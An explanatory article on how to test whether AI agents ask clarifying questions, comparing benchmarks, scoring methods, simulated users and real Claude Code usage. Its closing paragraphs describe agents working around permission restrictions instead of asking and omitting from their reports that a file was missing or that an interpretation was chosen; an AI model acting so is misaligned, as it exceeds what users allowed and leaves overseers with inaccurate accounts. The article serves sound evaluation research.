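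| It behaves correctly afterwards | Its accuracy on tanks under cloud and on empty, sunny woods |

The first measurement needs a separate copy of the model because asking a model about ambiguity makes it more likely to raise the subject later. For the third, a question is useful only if the two overseers answer it differently. Both answer "yes" to "Does this sunny picture of a tank count?", but one answers "yes" and the other "no" to "Should a tank under cloud count?"

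Suppose a model notices the ambiguity in 80 of 100 runs, asks in 40, asks a question that separates the concepts in 30, and then classifies correctly in 24. In the other 70 runs it guesses and is right in 35. Its final score is 59%, against 50% for a model that never asks. The score alone doesn't show that the biggest loss comes between noticing and asking. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) similarly divides the failures of coding agents into those of requirements, planning and coding.

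The tester also has to check that the planted ambiguity can be resolved only by asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) keeps a task only if models that can't ask pass it at most 5% of the time and at least one model passes it about 90% of the time when given the missing information. In the tank test, a model that can't ask should be right about half the time. A much higher score would mean that something in the photographs or the instructions reveals the overseer's intent.

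The clear tasks also need to be checked for ambiguity. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of tests for coding agents, found that 29 of the 113 tasks in one benchmark were underspecified, although the benchmark's creators had written the instructions from scratch and reviewed them. In two tasks it examined closely, the official solution followed one of two reasonable readings, and every agent followed the other. If a quarter of the "clear" tasks are ambiguous, many questions a tester counts as needless may be good ones.

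### Needless questions and missed ones

Suppose two models each do 100 ambiguous tasks and 400 clear ones, and each question counts as 1 unit of burden on the user. Model A asks about most of the ambiguous tasks but also about many of the clear ones. Model B asks far fewer questions. For now, assume that a question about an ambiguous task always resolves the ambiguity.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
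| Questions about the 100 ambiguous tasks | 80 | 50 |
| Questions about the 400 clear tasks | 120 | 8 |
| Ambiguities it doesn't ask about | 20 | 50 |
| Total cost if each of those costs 2.5 on average | 200 + 50 = 250 | 58 + 125 = 183 |
| Total cost if each of those costs 10 on average | 200 + 200 = 400 | 58 + 500 = 558 |

Model B is better when a wrong guess does little harm, and Model A is better when it does a lot. They are equally good when the penalty for not asking about an ambiguity is about 4.7.

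Many tests instead report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of questions that were needed) with recall (the share of ambiguities that the model asked about). Trinh and colleagues chose F1 to stop agents from scoring well by asking about everything. It does this, since an agent that resolves four of five ambiguities by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%. But F1 doesn't account for how much harm a wrong guess does. Model A has a precision of 40% and a recall of 80%, for an F1 of 53%. Model B has a precision of 86% and a recall of 50%, for an F1 of 63%, so it scores higher than Model A even when a wrong guess would delete somebody's files.

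The ranking also depends on how common ambiguity is. If only 5% of tasks were ambiguous instead of 20%, and both models' asking rates stayed the same, the penalty for a missed ambiguity would have to be about 19 before Model A ranked higher. Test sets often contain far more ambiguous tasks than ordinary work does. If testers publish separate asking rates for ambiguous and clear tasks, readers can redo the calculation with their own stakes.

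### Recognising an ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured the first two steps separately. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that annotators had sorted into ambiguous and clear. A typical ambiguous one is "Who played Annie?", since three film versions had different actresses. They tested ten language models on each question in two ways. In one, they asked the model whether the question was ambiguous. In the other, they asked it only to answer the question, and a second language model recorded whether the reply asked for clarification. They ran both tests with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question.

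These are the results for six of the models. The first two columns are from the runs without passages.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions, without passages | Asks about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
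| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when the prompt asked about ambiguity. When they had to answer the questions, none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Refusals were about as rare, so the models nearly always picked one meaning and answered.

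However, the same nine models were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, so they needed better judgement as well as more willingness to ask. They also called between 30% and 68% of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B gave that verdict almost equally often for both kinds. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds gives between 51% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. If a developer made GPT-4o ask whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would ask many needless questions. On the mix of 100 ambiguous and 400 clear tasks, it would ask about 80 of the ambiguous ones and 248 of the clear ones.

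The passages made the models more accurate, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions, which were already rare. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. When the models had to judge whether a question was ambiguous, the passages made eight of the ten better at recognising clear questions but made six worse at recognising ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suspect that the models treat relevant text as a sign that the question has an answer. Someone who tests a model without documents and then deploys it with a search tool may therefore overestimate how often it will ask.

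The kind of ambiguity also matters. When the models correctly called a question ambiguous, their explanations cited two things sharing a name more often than people's did. They cited scope less often, such as whether "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" asks for a continent or a single battle. A test that uses only shared names would probably overstate how well models recognize ambiguity. The models in this study are all old now, so its percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the method still applies.

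### Coding agents with missing details

Coding agents are convenient to study because tests can check the finished program. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started from SWE-bench Verified, 500 reports of real software problems that human reviewers had judged detailed enough to work from. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary, and the original was the control. GPT-4o also played the user. It could see the full report, and if asked for something the report didn't contain, it replied that it didn't have the information.

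When the instructions forced the agents to ask, the answers helped all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. In a separate experiment, the agents could decide whether to ask. A neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told them that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Neutral prompt: asks about vague reports | Asks about full reports | Stronger prompt: asks about vague reports | Asks about full reports |
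|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The stronger prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4, made Llama ask about nearly everything and, oddly, made DeepSeek almost stop asking. Testing with only one prompt would have given a misleading picture of most of these models. *LHAW* (2026), another test whose tasks have missing details, warns agents that an automatic grader will check their output and tells them to use a tool for asking the user. An agent that asks under those instructions may not ask an ordinary user who doesn't prompt it to.

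More questions did not reliably mean better results. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, averaged 6.0 questions per task, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0, yet they fixed similar shares of the problems. Claude tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a typical user wouldn't know.

The summaries were vaguer than many real reports, which tend to include some code or an error message. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also counted only questions in the first three turns. Memorisation is a more serious problem for anyone repeating the test. Leading models have memorised many of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and a model that has memorised the fix doesn't need to ask, so not asking isn't a sign of poor judgement. Trinh and colleagues used a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, for this reason.

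Trinh and colleagues also wanted agents to discover what was missing while they worked. They put three to five "blockers" (missing values, vague requirements or contradictory instructions) into each of 300 software and database tasks, and an agent had to resolve all of them to pass. In one database task, the agent must count "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't define "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it had full access, but only 11% when it could read the task and not the database. A test that shows a model only the request would miss most such ambiguities.

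Given all the missing information, the four models in the study solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5% to 39%. On the software tasks, success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. The all-or-nothing rule makes the models look worse at asking than they are, since an agent that finds each of four blockers 60% of the time finds all four in only 13% of attempts.

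In these tests, the missing information usually stops an agent from producing the right result, but an agent can still complete a task when the missing information is a restriction. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, 48 tasks in seven versions each. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or a restriction was either vague or missing. With complete instructions, agents completed the task and obeyed the restrictions in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out a restriction, agents completed the task just as often, but they obeyed the restriction in only 4.7% of runs and did both in none. That zero partly reflects the design, because agents failed for breaking a rule that nobody had told them. But the coffee robot is in the same situation, because it can deliver the coffee without ever having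 a reason to wonder about the laptop.

The agents rarely asked about restrictions. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues used the same agent's results with complete instructions to estimate how much an answer would have helped. They estimated that answers would have raised the success rate by about 24 percentage points when the goal was missing and by about 3 when a restriction was missing or vague.

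How often agents asked also depended heavily on the harness, the software that manages what the model sees and runs its tools. Under one harness, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three. The differences between models were smaller. A model's result under one harness may therefore not hold in a product that uses a different one.

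Finally, a tester has to decide what counts as asking. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which covers vague instructions for running computer systems, separates clarification from refusal, postponement and empty output. All four prevent a wrong action, but only clarification gives the user something to answer. *CONTRA* (2026) also gives important questions less weight the later they come. That makes sense for an agent that may have written a thousand lines of code before it asks.

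### When a correct answer doesn't help

Su and Healey's small models often asked about a financial table and still got the answer wrong. Testers can explain such failures more easily when they know the true rule behind the data. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built artificial data sets for concept bottleneck models.

In one data set, a model sorts pictures of cartoon robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" according to body parts such as the head, knees and feet. A standard concept bottleneck model that used the same concepts as the true rule was right 84.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92.0% after a perfect expert corrected its uncertain concepts. An ordinary neural network, which an expert can't correct this way, reached 88%.

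The researchers then gave the model a list of concepts that annotators might have written after seeing only some of the robots. Instead of "pointy feet", the list contained the six foot shapes in the training pictures. Four in ten test robots had a foot shape that wasn't on the list. Even after the expert corrected every listed concept, the model was right about only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest. The expert's answers were all correct, but none of the questions was about the missing concept. Three designs that were more elaborate and could use information outside the list did not beat the ordinary network either.

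A second experiment compared two sources of imperfect answers. A simulated expert was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model was about as accurate overall. The expert's answers produced 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have, while the language model's produced only 11%. The language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sources' answers about knees, the improvements swapped too. A tester should therefore check how accurate the answers are on the concepts the model asks about, not just on average.

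Some models became less accurate when their concept predictions were corrected. In a "label-free" concept bottleneck model, which used concepts chosen by a language model, perfect corrections lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. The model had learned to use information in its exact concept probabilities, so it treated 0.6 and 0.9 differently even though both amount to "yes". A correction replaces the probability with 1 or 0, which removes that information. Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by "correcting" models with their own rounded predictions, which added no new information and lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Any test that feeds answers back into a model could include the same control.

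The second data set measures how much work the questions save. A model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It gives a verdict only when it is confident enough to be right 99% of the time, and otherwise asks a person to check particular rows, columns or blocks. The measure is

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards decided} - \text{average share of concepts checked}$$

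With up to three checks per uncertain board, the standard model decided 84.0% of the boards and saved 81.9% of the work. With no limit on checks, it decided 88.5% but saved only 74.5%, though these figures varied a good deal between training runs. Beyond a few checks, the person's extra effort outweighed the extra verdicts.

The robot pictures would also suit the test with two coinciding concepts, because researchers can set how often each combination of body parts appears. They could train the model on pictures in which every robot with a square head has pointy feet, then test it on square-headed robots with flat feet. Skirzyński and colleagues did not try this. In their experiments a fixed formula picks the questions, so the results show how much answers help a model, but not whether it would notice that it needs one.

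### Simulated users and real ones

A language model plays the user in most of these tests, because people are slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, and compared them with 31 simulators talking to the same agent.

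The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave more details at once than real customers, who might say only "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". They were also more polite and complained less when something went wrong. Short messages made up 29% of those from real customers and 1% of those from GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer.

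A test of asking will overrate agents that never ask if the simulator volunteers everything, because that leaves less to ask about. It will also overrate agents that ask a lot if the simulator answers every question fully. Suppose that real users give a usable answer only 40% of the time, and that each unresolved ambiguity carries a penalty of 10. Model A then leaves 20 + 48 = 68 ambiguities unresolved, for a total penalty of 880. Model B leaves 50 + 30 = 80, for a total of 858. Model A, which asks more, now does worse than Model B because its earlier advantage depended on a helpful user.

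Simulated users are also unreliable judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's manner much more favourably than people did. The automatic score compared the final state of a database with the expected one, but people judged 70.6% of the conversations it counted as failures to be successful.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on similar tasks. Changing the language model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so the errors could cancel out in an average. They were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

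Checking one program against another doesn't fix this. *ClarEval* (2026) tested its rule-based simulator, which decides whether a coding agent has asked the right question, against a language model, and the two agreed on 193 of 200 decisions. That suggests the rules are consistent, but the simulator and the model could both differ from a real programmer. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to behave more like a person, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

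They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from every domain, with people. For a test of asking, the smaller set should include both ambiguous and clear tasks, and the people should resemble the system's actual users. The tester can then compare how often people and simulators give usable answers and how often the agent succeeds with each, and check whether the models rank in the same order. If the simulator needs adjusting, the final check should use different conversations from those used to adjust it.

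Even this would leave out users who haven't already formed a preference, such as an owner who has never thought about coffee near a laptop. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study played customers whose wishes were written down for them.

### Evidence from agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude itself sorted the reasons for a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

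| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the third reason is clearly about ambiguity in the request, although a choice between approaches can also reveal a preference the user hadn't mentioned. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

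New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let Claude act without approving each step, so they may have interrupted more because they supervised it differently. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions may mark places where Claude should have asked, but the study can't show how many.

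Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Nobody knows which requests were ambiguous, so nobody can calculate how many ambiguities Claude missed. A request that Claude misread and finished without asking would look like any other completed task. Real use shows how often an agent asks, but testers still need to plant an ambiguity to find out whether it asks at the right time.

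When Claude Code stops to request access or approval, the issue is more permission than ambiguity. A model can understand what the user wants and what is blocking it, and still work around the restriction instead of asking whether it may continue. A test made up only of vague requests would not detect this, so tests should also include clear requests where a restriction blocks the task.

Other failures are only failures to report. A model might find that a file is missing, carry on without it and never tell the user, even though the request was clear. Such omissions can also distort a test of asking. If a model notices an ambiguity, chooses one meaning and doesn't mention the choice in its final message, the message looks the same as if the model had never noticed. A tester has to compare the message with the record of what the model did to tell the two cases apart.
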